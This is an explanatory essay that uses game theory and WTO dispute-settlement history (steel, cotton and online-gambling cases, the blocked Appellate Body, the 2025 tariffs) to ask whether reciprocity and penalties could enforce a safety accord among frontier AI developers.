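# Can Trade-Style Penalties and Reciprocity Hold AI Developers to a Shared Safety Accord?

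## How an agreement can hold without a court to enforce it

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. An accord among them is an agreement on safety practices or the pace of development, whether or not a government is party to it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. One obstacle, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), is that each firm may expect a rival to press ahead if it slows down.

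Countries have long dealt with a similar problem in international trade. The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers its members' agreed rules on tariffs and other trade barriers, but it has no power to enforce them directly. Yet the average tariff on industrial goods fell from about 40 percent in 1947 to less than 4 percent by the late 1990s, according to *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* (Maggi, 1999). One explanation is that trade agreements are self-enforcing, which means that each party keeps the agreement because it would lose more than it gained by breaking it. A country that raises a tariff it promised to keep low can expect its partners to raise theirs.

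### The gain from deviating alone

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes AI developers as facing a free-rider problem. One developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, but its competitors would bear most of the harm. All developers may therefore prefer everyone to be careful, yet each still gains by being a little less careful than the rest.

Game theorists model this situation as a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose two developers each choose, in every period, whether to comply with an agreed safety standard or deviate from it, openly or in secret. If both comply, each earns 3. If only one complies, it earns 0 and the other earns 5, because the developer that deviates spends less or finishes sooner. If both deviate, each earns 1. Each developer therefore earns more by deviating, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other complies, 1 instead of 0 if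 it deviates). In a single round, both deviate and earn 1, though both would prefer to earn 3.

Tariffs can produce the same result. When a large country taxes an import, the world price of that good falls, so foreign exporters bear part of the burden. Bagwell and Staiger (2016), in *The Design of Trade Agreements*, show that governments acting on this incentive set tariffs too high, and that both can gain from suitable reciprocal cuts. They add, however, that if the countries are unequal enough, the larger one may prefer the tariff war to free trade. A developer with a big lead could likewise prefer a race to an accord.

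The payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 are an illustration, and an AI race need not fit them. In the idealised race of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earned 2 each per round and two safe players only 1 each, so an agreement to play safe would have left both worse off within a round. The dilemma appeared over the race as a whole, because unsafe play built up a risk of losing everything. Two safe players could expect 59 each in total, while two unsafe players could expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping disaster. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the risk of disaster exceeds about 13 percent, and a developer that puts the risk lower would see no gain in an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh found in an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), that when disaster risk is high relative to profits, firms may want to stop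 if and only if their rivals stop. Such firms fail to stop more because they doubt their rivals will than because they are tempted to race ahead.

### What repetition changes

Suppose the two developers face the same choice every period, with no fixed end. Each follows what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, complying as long as the other has complied and deviating forever after any deviation.

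How well the threat works depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 for how much a party values the next period's payoff relative to this period's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 1 in the next period is worth 0.9 now. A developer that always complies receives

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A developer that deviates receives 5 once and then 1 in every later period:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

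Compliance is worth at least as much as deviation when the first sum is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-period gain from deviating. The denominator is that gain plus the 2 per period the deviator loses once cooperation collapses. The required δ therefore rises with the gain from deviating and falls with the per-period loss that follows.

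The threat is credible in that a party loses nothing by carrying it out, since deviating is the best reply to a rival that will always deviate. But after a collapse both parties would gain by forgiving each other and starting again, and the threat is weaker against a developer that expects forgiveness. Kovenock and Thursby (1992), in *GATT, Dispute Settlement and Cooperation*, acknowledge this difficulty but doubt its importance, since the wish for revenge may make parties less willing to forgive.

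The discount factor δ depends on more than patience. Maggi writes it as δ = he^(−rL), where h is the probability that the relationship continues for another period, r is the rate at which a party discounts time, and L is the length of a period, which he interprets as the time needed to observe a partner's policy and respond. With a response time of one year, a discount rate of 10 percent a year and a 90 percent chance that the relationship survives the year, δ is about 0.81. A developer that expects the race to end soon has a low h, and therefore a low δ, however patient its managers are.

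### When a deviation goes unanswered

So far the punishment has arrived one period after the offence. Let k stand for the number of periods in which a deviator earns 5 before the other party responds. Deviation is then worth

5(1 − δᵏ) / (1 − δ) + δᵏ / (1 − δ),

where the first term is the stream of 5s during the delay and the second is the stream of 1s after it. Setting this against 3 / (1 − δ) and simplifying gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or

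δᵏ ≥ 0.5.

With k = 1 this is the earlier condition. With k = 4 the discount factor δ must be at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84. For a developer whose δ is 0.8, complying is worth 15. Deviating is worth 9 if the response comes after one period, 14.8 if it comes after three and 16.8 if it comes after four, so this developer would comply if the delay were three periods but deviate if it were four.

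Kovenock and Thursby derived the general form of this result for the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, whose dispute procedure was notoriously slow. Delay weakens deterrence because a country that breaks the agreement discounts a later punishment more heavily and enjoys its gain for longer.

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon, 1998) has an equivalent condition in continuous time. With the payoffs used here, the discount rate multiplied by the detection lag must be no more than about 0.69. A party that discounts the future at 10 percent a year would still comply if detection took almost seven years. A company that expects its market to be unrecognisable within a year or two might have a discount rate of 100 percent a year, and the lag would then have to stay under about eight months.

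Even this example may be too optimistic for AI, because it assumes that the deviator's advantage ends when the others respond. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that races in secret keeps its lead after its rival finds out, and the longer the rival takes to find out, the larger the lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adds that growth in computing power during a pause shortens the response window, the time in which others can still answer a secret deviation before its gain is locked in.

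### The rule, the evidence, the penalty and who applies it

The arithmetic depends on things that an actual agreement has to settle. The agreement needs a rule that separates compliance from deviation, evidence, a penalty, and someone to apply it. The evidence determines how long a deviation can continue before anyone responds. An agreement can be precise about one of these and omit the rest. For example, a company might promise in detail to test its models but let nobody check.

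Monitoring means gathering evidence, often imperfect, about whether parties comply. Verification is monitoring that is good enough, and shared widely enough, for the parties to agree on whether a violation occurred. Without verification, a party that complied may still face a penalty.

Trade agreements penalize violations through reciprocity, in which each party answers concessions with concessions and withdrawals with withdrawals. The WTO caps the withdrawal at the harm done. *Trade Agreements with Limited Punishments* (Lockwood and Zissimos, 2002) showed that countries can never reach completely free trade under such a limit. Other arrangements use graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and grow with the seriousness or repetition of violations. Mild penalties do less damage when they fall on the wrong party, but they also deter less. If the two developers answered a deviation with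 a single period of mutual deviation and then went back to complying, the deviator would gain 2 at once and lose 2 a period later, which would not deter any party that discounts the future at all. Two periods of punishment would deter a party with δ of at least 0.62, while the grim trigger requires only 0.5.

Who applies the penalty matters most when the parties are unequal. Maggi illustrates this with three countries in a ring, each importing only from the neighbour on its right and exporting only to the neighbour on its left. An exporter whose customer raises a tariff has no imports from that customer to tax in return, so no bilateral agreement can hold. If the third country joins in the punishment, some liberalisation becomes possible. This helps because trade between each pair is one-sided. Maggi finds that collective punishment adds nothing between equal partners, because a country that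 expects both partners to retaliate will cheat both at once, doubling its gain along with its loss. When outsiders can help, he concludes, they should threaten no more than is needed to sustain cooperation. For AI, this suggests that a small developer wronged by a large one may have little to withhold, and that customers, chip suppliers or governments might have to supply the pressure.

### What written terms add

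If fear of retaliation is enough to make parties cooperate, it is not obvious why they need a written agreement. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1987 that countries in a repeated tariff game can sustain free trade without a binding agreement. Kovenock and Thursby objected that such models give an explicit treaty no role, although governments plainly care about their treaties.

A repeated game usually has many equilibria, patterns of behaviour in which no party gains by changing course alone. Two developers with δ = 0.9 can sustain permanent compliance, but also permanent deviation, because a developer that complies alone earns 0. Maggi notes that repeated tariff games typically have a great many equilibria, some of them very wasteful, and that an institution such as the WTO may help countries settle on a better one. In Fudenberg and Koh's AI model, racing and restraint are both equilibria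 at intermediate levels of disaster risk. Nobody has to compel the firms to choose restraint in that range, but each needs a reason to expect it of the other, and a public text that both have signed is one such reason.

Written terms also settle what counts as a deviation. Bagwell and Staiger expect trade negotiators to begin by choosing transparent policy instruments, such as tariffs, which are published numbers, so that governments know what they have agreed to and can monitor compliance. "Responsible development" has no comparable measure, so two developers who both sincerely promise it may each conclude that the other has cheated.

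Kovenock and Thursby propose a further effect, "international obligation": a government that breaks an explicit promise suffers lost goodwill, embarrassment or bad conscience, even if nobody retaliates. Their evidence is that governments had taken more than two hundred disputes to GATT, whose rules most members' courts could not directly enforce. They assume the size of this loss rather than measure it. In the two-developer example, a one-time loss of 1 for breaking the promise would lower the required discount factor from 0.5 to about 0.33. If the deviation goes unanswered for four periods, the same loss lowers the requirement only from 0.84 to 0.82, so a company's attachment to its word would do little to make up for slow detection.

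Kovenock and Thursby also warn that a treaty can demand too much. If it sets tariffs so low that countries still gain by breaking it, despite their obligation, it may achieve no more than tacit cooperation would have. In one version of their model, tariffs end up higher than with no treaty. An AI accord that demands more restraint than its signers can sustain may run the same risk.

### Bargaining over which deal to keep

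Everything above supports the common view that cooperation is easier when the parties expect to deal with one another for a long time. Fearon accepts that this makes a deal easier to enforce, but points out that the parties must first agree on which deal to enforce. There are nearly always several deals that everyone would prefer to no deal, and the parties rank them differently.

He models the bargaining as a war of attrition between two states and two possible deals. Each state holds out for the deal it prefers, forgoing the benefits of cooperation until one of them gives in. If both expect the agreement to last and care about the distant future, getting the better deal matters much more to them than waiting a little longer, so both hold out longer. The same concern for the future that makes an agreement easier to keep can therefore delay reaching one. In the equilibria where agreement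 does not come at once, halving the discount rate doubles the expected delay.

Fearon finds that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to sustain, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to break them. Suppose that mutual compliance gives one developer 4 and the other 2, instead of 3 each. The disadvantaged developer now needs a discount factor of at least (5 − 2) / (5 − 1) = 0.75, even with an immediate response. A limit on the pace of development could easily be lopsided in this way, since it may keep a company that is behind from catching up.

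Fearon also concludes that states have no reason to bargain seriously if they expect any deal to be unenforceable. They may refuse forever, or concede at once with no intention of complying. Serious negotiations should therefore occur mostly where monitoring and enforcement were already manageable, so the treaties that lasted overrepresent the easier cases. A quick signature is also weak evidence that the signers expect to be held to the agreement.

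### What an AI accord might require, and of whom

Some of the commitments likely to appear in an AI accord suit this kind of enforcement better than others. If developers promise to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, outsiders can see whether a company has published results, but not so easily whether the tests were any good. If they promise security measures against theft of a model or against a model's own misuse of computer systems, a lapse may go unnoticed until something goes wrong. Audits mainly provide evidence of whether developers are keeping their other commitments. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator embedded in a company, such as the independent organisation METR, could shorten or remove the lag before rivals learn of progress on unreleased models. Limits on the pace of development are probably the most tempting to break, and they restrict work that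 a company can do entirely in private.

An accord among companies commits only those that sign it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed one with President Donald Trump in September 2026, with no announced enforcement mechanism, as Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A chip supplier's signature could matter a good deal if the supplier agreed to withhold chips from a violator. Developers in other countries, and companies that do not yet exist, would remain free to do as they liked unless their own governments joined or the signers found a way to penalize staying outside.

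## The World Trade Organization and retaliation limited to the harm done

The WTO's members have written rules for deciding whether a country has broken a trade promise and how far its partners may withdraw their own promises in return. They agreed to these rules because the older procedure under GATT had largely stopped working. An accused country could block the case against it, and Tijmes (2013), in *Jurisprudential developments on the purpose of WTO suspension of obligations*, counts only one dispute in which GATT's members ever authorised retaliation.

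According to *Self-Enforcing Trade* (Bown 2009), American officials found this too weak and pushed for a stronger system in the negotiations that created the WTO. Other governments accepted it largely because they disliked the alternative, which was the United States' growing use of Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974. Section 301 lets the United States judge other countries' trade practices itself and set its own penalties.

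### From complaint to retaliation

The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* sets the timetable. The complaining country first asks for talks. The other country has 10 days to reply and 30 days to begin them. If the talks fail within 60 days, the complaining country may ask for a panel, which normally has three members, none of them a citizen of either country.

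The request for a panel goes to the Dispute Settlement Body, on which every WTO member sits. That body must set up the panel by its second meeting on the request, unless everyone present, including the complainant, agrees not to. The accused country can therefore delay the case by one meeting but cannot stop it. If the panel finds a breach, it presumes that the breach did harm unless the accused country shows otherwise.

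Either side may then appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven members. The procedure allows about 12 months from the creation of the panel to the adoption of a final ruling. A country that loses gets a "reasonable period" to comply, normally no longer than 15 months. If it still has not complied, the two sides have 20 days to agree on compensation. After that, the complainant may ask permission to suspend concessions, for instance by raising a tariff it had promised to keep low. If the other country disputes the amount, arbitrators set it within about two months of the compliance deadline.

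The arbitrators must keep the retaliation equivalent to the harm the violation causes. The complainant should retaliate in the sector where the violation occurred if it can. Otherwise it should retaliate in another sector under the same agreement, and only as a last resort under a different agreement, which is called cross-retaliation.

Even if everyone meets the deadlines, a complainant may wait 31 months before it can retaliate, and it cannot recover its losses from that period. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* points out that WTO remedies cover only future harm and become available only after the full appeal. Suppose a barrier costs foreign exporters $100 million a year. If the government removes it on the last day of the reasonable period, after about 29 months, the exporters have lost some $240 million and the government owes them nothing.

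### Steel, cotton and online gambling

On 20 March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30 percent on many kinds of imported steel. The tariffs were a safeguard, a temporary barrier that WTO rules permit when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. The European Union and seven other members complained, and they won before a panel in July 2003 and before the Appellate Body on 10 November.

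Countries can retaliate sooner against safeguards than in other disputes, and the EU had already listed about $2.2 billion of American exports to target. The list included citrus fruit from Florida, an important state in the coming presidential election. Bush lifted the tariffs on 4 December, days before the European ones would have started. The threat probably influenced his decision a good deal, but American manufacturers that bought steel had also lobbied against the tariffs, and Bush said the tariffs had served their purpose. Foreign steelmakers got no compensation for more than twenty months of lost sales.

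Brazil's complaint about American cotton subsidies took much longer. Brazil asked for consultations in September 2002 and won on appeal in March 2005. The United States changed some of the programmes, but after further litigation the WTO ruled in 2008 that it had not done enough. In August 2009, almost seven years after the complaint, arbitrators allowed Brazil to retaliate by $147.3 million a year for one group of subsidies, plus an amount for export credit guarantees that would vary each year. Brazil calculated a total of about $829 million for 2010. Under the arbitrators' formula, that was enough for Brazil to suspend some protection of American intellectual property as well as raise tariffs.

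In April 2010, just before the tariffs were due to begin, the United States agreed to pay $147.3 million a year into a fund for Brazilian cotton growers. This let Congress keep subsidising American growers until it wrote a new farm law. The two governments closed the case in October 2014 with a final payment of $300 million. Brazil's threat produced money and some reform, but for four years the United States was in effect paying for the right not to comply.

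Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country of fewer than 100,000 people, had less success. It complained in March 2003 that American laws shut out its online gambling companies. The Appellate Body agreed in part in April 2005, and the United States missed its deadline of 3 April 2006 to comply. Antigua estimated its annual loss at $3.4 billion, while the United States estimated it at $500,000. In December 2007 the arbitrators set the figure at $21 million, about one part in 700,000 of American national output.

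Antigua also had no good way of inflicting even that much harm. A small country, unlike a large one, cannot push part of a tariff's cost onto foreigners. *The WTO* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2009) sets out the standard model with competitive markets, in which a small country's best tariff is therefore zero, whatever other countries do. If Antigua had taxed American goods, Antiguans would have paid more for them and American exporters would hardly have noticed.

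The arbitrators therefore allowed Antigua to cross-retaliate by suspending its protection of American copyrights, patents and trademarks, up to a value of $21 million a year. Antigua obtained formal authorisation in January 2013, but for years afterwards it did not use it and kept asking for a settlement. Because it depends on American tourists and goodwill, Antigua had reasons to be cautious even with authorisation.

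Larger countries are also cautious about retaliating. Retaliation raises prices in the country that imposes it, which is one reason members seldom use it even with permission, according to Alexovičová (2024) in *Enforcement of Multilateral Trade Regulation by Non-State Actors*. She nonetheless describes the record of compliance with rulings as not bad, and says members also comply to protect their reputations and because they want others to comply. No official brings cases on the WTO's behalf, so a violation can continue indefinitely if no member thinks it worth challenging. The number of such violations is unknown.

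### What the cap costs in deterrence

In the two-developer example, with its payoffs of 3, 5 and 1, compliance required a discount factor of 0.5. Suppose a rule now limits retaliation, so that a party that has deviated earns 2.5 in each later period instead of 1. The requirement becomes

δ ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 2.5) = 0.8.

If the punished payoff is 2.9, the required δ is about 0.95, and at 3 no amount of patience is enough. Delay also raises the required δ. If the punished payoff is 2.5 and the response takes four periods, δ must be at least 0.95, compared with 0.84 for the full punishment after the same delay.

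In this example, a sufficiently patient party still complies fully. Lockwood and Zissimos reach the more pessimistic result that countries cannot achieve free trade, however patient they are. Their result differs because a tariff can take any value, so a country can cheat a little. In their model, partners can match a deviating country's tariff but not exceed it.

A simple formula shows why this matters. Let 100 stand for the tariff each of two countries would set in an all-out tariff war, and let a country with tariff a, facing a partner with tariff b, earn

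a − b − (a² + b²) / 200

per period. Free trade gives both countries 0, and a tariff war gives both −100. Starting from free trade, a country that raises its tariff to 10 gains 9.5 before its partner reacts. The partner then matches the tariff, and each country earns −1 in every later period. At δ = 0.9 those losses add up to 9, so the small violation pays. A country with δ = 0.99 would lose 99 by the same move. But it could raise its tariff to 1 instead, gaining 0.995 at once and losing 0.99 afterwards.

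A small enough violation is always profitable because the immediate gain is proportional to the tariff, while the later loss grows with its square. In this example, countries with δ = 0.9 can sustain tariffs of about 5.3 but nothing lower. Countries can still cooperate under the cap on retaliation, since a tariff of 5.3 is far better than one of 100, but punishment cannot eliminate tariffs entirely.

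The result depends on countries respecting the cap even when they would rather retaliate harder. Lockwood and Zissimos assume that a country that exceeds the cap loses political goodwill, and they acknowledge that their model does not explain why.

They then extend the loss of goodwill to the country that deviates first. That country loses goodwill if it raises a tariff above its previous level, but not if it fails to make a promised cut, perhaps because its legislature refuses. Countries can now get tariffs below 5.3, but only in steps. Suppose tariffs stand at 5 and both countries have promised to cut them to 4.5. A country that leaves its tariff at 5 gains 0.48 in that period, and its partner then goes back to 5. If 4.5 would have been the final level, the country later loses only 0.43, so it would break its promise. If a further cut to 4.2 was due in the next period, it loses 0.66, so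 it keeps its promise.

Each tariff cut therefore depends on the prospect of another. An immediate move to free trade fails because it leaves no further cuts to promise. This fits the history of trade negotiations, in which tariffs fell over several decades and stopped a little above zero. Other economists have explained the pattern differently. In one account, as workers leave protected industries and lose their specialised skills, governments gain less from protecting those industries and can cut tariffs further.

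### A price for breaking the rules or pressure to keep them

Whether the cap is a defect depends on what retaliation is for. The legal scholars Warren Schwartz and Alan Sykes argued in 2002 that it works like damages for breach of contract. *Trade Skirmishes and Safeguards* (Beshkar 2009) explains that their view draws on efficient breach, the idea that a party should be able to break a promise and make good the other side's loss if it gains more than the other side loses. A penalty equal to the harm permits such breaches, which a heavier penalty would prevent.

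In the two-developer example, a developer that deviates alone gains 2 and the other loses 3. If the deviator had to compensate the other developer for that loss, it would comply. If circumstances raised its gain to 4, it would deviate and still have a net gain of 1 after giving up 3, and the other developer would be no worse off. To secure compliance in both cases, the penalty would have to exceed 4.

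The legal texts support both positions. The WTO's procedure makes withdrawal of the offending measure the first objective, with compensation only a temporary substitute and retaliation a last resort. This suggests that a country is not entitled to keep the measure by offering compensation or accepting retaliation. But the procedure also limits retaliation to the harm done, which will not persuade a country that gains more from the measure than the harm it causes. Tijmes reports that most scholars think retaliation should induce compliance, and suspects that the negotiators may have left the question open on purpose.

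According to Tijmes, arbitrators say that retaliation exists to induce compliance, but they mostly set its amount to restore the balance between the parties, with some exceptions, notably for subsidies that the rules prohibit outright. They leave the complainant free to choose its targets, so it can direct a limited amount of retaliation where it will cause the most political trouble. This is how Florida's citrus growers were drawn into a dispute about steel.

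It matters most whether retaliation is meant to restore a balance or to press for compliance when harm is hard to prove. A complainant that cannot show a loss has no balance to restore, so it should not retaliate for that purpose. It could still justify retaliation as pressure to comply.

Retaliation is also a poor form of damages. A payment moves money from one party to the other, but a retaliatory tariff destroys some of the gains from trade for both, as Beshkar emphasises. The cotton settlement came closer than any tariff could to the damages Schwartz and Sykes had in mind, and the United States agreed to it only because it was about to face a retaliatory tariff.

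### Escape clauses

Governments sign trade agreements without knowing what pressures they will face in ten years. Escape clauses, such as the WTO's safeguard rules, let them openly suspend a promise in hard times. Without such clauses, a cautious government might promise very little.

Outsiders cannot see how much political pressure a government is under. Bagwell and Staiger (2004), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause*, model an agreement with a low tariff ceiling for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times. If governments lose nothing by using the higher ceiling, they will always claim that times are exceptional, and the lower ceiling will have no effect. An escape clause is therefore worth having only if governments must give something up to use it.

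They examine several possible consequences for a government that uses the clause. It could owe its partners a payment, or it could have to set its tariff at exactly the higher level, which is unattractive unless the pressure is strong. It could also lose access to the clause for a time afterwards. Under a WTO rule of this last kind, a government that has used a safeguard for an industry must wait as long as the safeguard lasted before it can protect that industry again.

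Under GATT, a country that used the escape clause had to compensate its partners or let them retaliate at once by withdrawing equivalent concessions. This discouraged false claims of emergency, but it also exposed governments with genuine emergencies to retaliation. The WTO relaxed the rule, so a safeguard can now run for three years without retaliation if a panel finds it justified. Bagwell and Staiger see a possible conflict between this change and their result, because the change removes a deterrent to false claims.

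Beshkar argues that the panel makes up for the lack of automatic retaliation, even though it sometimes gets cases wrong and cannot enforce anything. Suppose a government gains 1 from a false claim and would lose 2 from equivalent retaliation. Under GATT's rule, every government that uses the clause loses 2, even if its claim is honest. Now suppose a panel decides instead, and rejects 80 percent of false claims and 10 percent of honest ones. A government with a false claim would lose 1.6 on average, more than the 1 it would gain, so it does not make the claim. An honest government would lose only 0.2 on average. But if the panel caught fewer than half of the false claims, making them would become profitable again. Beshkar likewise concludes that GATT's cruder rule is better when panels are too inaccurate.

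He also finds that governments need less patience to sustain an agreement with a panel than without one. The steel dispute broadly fits his account. Bush's tariffs would have been safe from retaliation for three years if the panel had found them justified. They ended less than four weeks after the final ruling against them.

### The empty Appellate Body and the tariffs since 2025

The procedure is vulnerable because any member can stop the Dispute Settlement Body from appointing appeal judges. Panels, rulings and retaliation, by contrast, go ahead unless every member objects. The United States has blocked new appointments, and in 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three members it needs to hear a case.

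On 24 November 2026 Colombia, speaking for 132 members, proposed appointing new appeal judges for the 102nd time. The United States, which had done the most to bring about binding rulings, again refused, keeping the appeal stage, the last in the system, closed. It maintains that the appeal judges had created obligations to which members never agreed, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

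A country that loses before a panel can therefore appeal "into the void". Nobody hears the appeal, so the ruling never becomes final and authorised retaliation never begins. The United States did this in January 2023, after panels had ruled against its 2018 tariffs on steel and aluminium. The EU had changed its law in 2021 so that it could retaliate in such cases without the WTO's permission.

In April 2020, nineteen WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, in which a pool of ten arbitrators hears appeals between participants. It grew to 62 members, with 60.4 percent of world trade, when Cambodia joined in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China, the EU, Japan and Brazil belong to it, but the United States does not, so members cannot use it against American tariffs.

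Those tariffs rose sharply from February 2025, when President Donald Trump began to impose duties under a 1977 emergency powers law. He started with Canada, Mexico and China, and in April added a baseline tariff of 10 percent on most other countries. Trading partners answered very differently:

| Partner | Response in 2025 |
|---|---|
| China | Raised tariffs on American goods to 125 percent while American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145 percent, and restricted exports of rare-earth minerals. In May both sides cut their tariffs by 115 percentage points. |
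| Canada | Offered border measures for a 30-day pause in February, put 25 percent tariffs on about C$30 billion of American goods in March, and dropped most of them in September. |
| Mexico | Offered border measures for the same pause and did not retaliate with tariffs. |
| European Union | Prepared retaliation, suspended it, and in July accepted a 15 percent tariff on most of its exports. |

None of these governments waited for a WTO ruling. China had a very large market and controlled minerals that American factories could not easily buy elsewhere. It got a rapid truce by retaliating far beyond what arbitrators would have allowed. Partners that depended more on American customers or American military protection mostly made concessions. Four cases cannot isolate the effect of size, but they are consistent with Antigua's experience.

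American courts did more than any trading partner to remove the tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the emergency law gave the president no power to impose them. Four days later the administration used a different law to impose a 10 percent tariff, which expired in July after the 150 days that law allows. The Court of International Trade, which hears American customs cases, had ruled in May that this tariff was unlawful too, but it gave relief only to the parties in that case, and the government appealed. James (2026), in *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*, describes a class action of 2 December that seeks to extend refunds to other importers.

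In a larger dispute over the emergency tariffs themselves, government lawyers argued in August that a judge had overstepped his authority by ordering refunds for companies that had never sued (ABC News, *Government fights trade judge’s order for tariff refunds to all importers*, 2026). *Despite Trump administration’s efforts to limit tariff refunds* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that by November importers were seeking automatic repayment of $166 billion. These refunds would cover past losses, which WTO remedies do not, but they would go to American importers and not to foreign exporters who lost sales.

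The administration has since returned to Section 301, putting additional duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on Brazilian goods after two investigations. Brazil held consultations in September 2026 and asked for a panel on 24 November. The United States objected, but it can do so only once, so Brazil can expect to get its panel. If Brazil wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

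### A small developer, a large one and a violation nobody can undo

An AI accord with WTO-style enforcement would probably work best between developers of similar size, for violations that do modest, repeated harm. Two large companies that had agreed to share reports of security incidents could each stop sharing if the other did. A small developer in the same accord would be in Antigua's position, because retaliation limited to its provable loss might be trivial to a large rival. Cross-retaliation would help only if the small developer controlled something valuable, such as a widely used safety tool or a patent.

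The WTO's timetable would be far too slow. Its lag is 31 months, while the previous section's example of a company that discounts the future at 100 percent a year allowed a lag of only about eight. Private arbitrators could work faster than governments do, but they would still have to decide how much harm a violation had done, which is a harder problem for AI safety than the delay.

If a developer skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, its rivals may have lost a few customers or nothing. An arbitrator limited to authorising equivalent retaliation would then allow very little, even though the developer had exposed everyone to a serious risk. If the untested model causes a catastrophe, no withdrawal of concessions could match the harm, and there may be nobody able to withdraw them. The people most at risk would also mostly be members of the public, whose losses do not count in a procedure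 that compares harm between signers. An accord would do better to fix penalties in advance according to how dangerous the conduct is, whether or not anyone can yet show damage.

A capped penalty is also poor at deterring breakout, a secret advance that aims at a lasting lead. Suppose a deviating developer has some chance of gaining a lead that earns it 5 in every later period, whatever the others do. If it fails, it is punished from the next period on. At δ = 0.9 and with a punished payoff of 1, compliance is worthwhile as long as the chance of success is below about 44 percent. Under the capped penalty, which leaves the developer a payoff of 2.5, that limit falls to about 11 percent. If the lead is certain, no later penalty can deter the developer, and only preventing the violation or catching it early would help.

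Letting developers exit lawfully in return for a penalty might still work in a narrower form. A developer could have a real reason to suspend a commitment, for example if a company outside the accord had released a dangerous model and the developer needed to study the same capability to defend against it. The accord could allow this if the developer gave public notice, accepted a known penalty and let an independent panel review its claim. Secret deviation would carry a much heavier penalty, so a developer would have reason to announce what it was doing, provided it believed the others were likely to find out anyway.

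## Hidden trade barriers and the problem of uncertain evidence

A government that raises a tariff has to publish it so that importers know what to pay. It can keep out the same goods less visibly, through inspections that foreign products repeatedly fail or an informal arrangement that favours domestic suppliers. Foreign exporters then see only weak sales, which a recession or a better local product could also explain. The United States and Japan spent much of the 1980s arguing over whether hidden barriers of this kind existed.

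The calculations so far assumed that parties eventually detect any deviation and never mistake compliance for one. Without those assumptions, parties sometimes have to punish each other even though both have complied.

### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Economists first analyzed this problem in price-fixing cartels, whose members are tempted to cut prices secretly or sell more than their share. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies firms that agree to restrict output to keep the price high. Each firm knows its own output and the market price, but it cannot observe the other firms' output or the strength of demand. If the price falls, another firm may have overproduced, or customers may have bought less.

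The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes a price war more likely. If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the war well, the extra risk outweighs the gain and no firm cheats.

The price still falls below the trigger now and then, because demand is sometimes weak. Every firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so weak demand must be to blame. They have to fight the price war anyway, because if they excused low prices for this reason, they could all overproduce without risk and would start doing so. In this model, recurrent price wars help sustain collusion, though many economists had taken them as a sign that attempts at collusion were failing.

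Suppose the two developers with payoffs of 3, 5 and 1 have a δ of 0.9 and rely on a shared indicator, such as the number of security incidents across the industry. It sets off an alarm 80 percent of the time when one of them deviates and 10 percent of the time when both comply. After an alarm, both deviate for two periods and then return to compliance. An alarm reduces each developer's payoff by about 2.9 in present value. Deviating raises the chance of an alarm by 70 percentage points, so the expected loss from deviating is 2.04, just over the immediate gain of 2. With only one period of punishment, the expected loss would be 1.16, and both would deviate.

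Both developers therefore always comply, so every punishment is a false punishment, a penalty on a party that complied. On average they comply for ten periods, then a false alarm leads them to punish each other for two. The accord is worth 27.1 to each of them, compared with 30 with perfect evidence and 10 without an accord. The grim trigger would also deter them, but it would reduce the accord's value to 20.5 because a false alarm eventually sets it off. With perfect evidence, its severity would do no harm, because nobody would ever have to carry out the threat.

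The results get worse quickly as the false-alarm rate rises, even if the indicator still catches 80 percent of deviations:

| False-alarm rate | Periods of punishment needed | Share of time spent in punishment | Value of the accord to each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 | 17 percent | 27.1 |
| 20 percent | 4 | 44 percent | 22.4 |
| 30 percent | 8 | 71 percent | 17.9 |
| 35 percent | No length is enough | – | 10 (no cooperation) |

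If p is the false-alarm rate, q the chance of an alarm after a deviation and n the number of punishment periods, the condition for compliance with these payoffs is

δ(1 − δⁿ)(q − 2p) ≥ 1 − δ.

False alarms weaken a developer's incentive to comply in two ways. A developer that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to comply. False alarms also make the accord less valuable, so a developer has less to lose if the accord breaks down.

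### When each side has its own evidence

All the firms in the cartel see the same price, so they all know when a price war should begin. Governments, however, often have evidence that their partners cannot see. A company that complains about a foreign market may have to reveal business secrets to prove its case, which makes its government reluctant to publish what it knows. Park (2009), in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, asks what two equally large countries can achieve when each has evidence the other cannot see.

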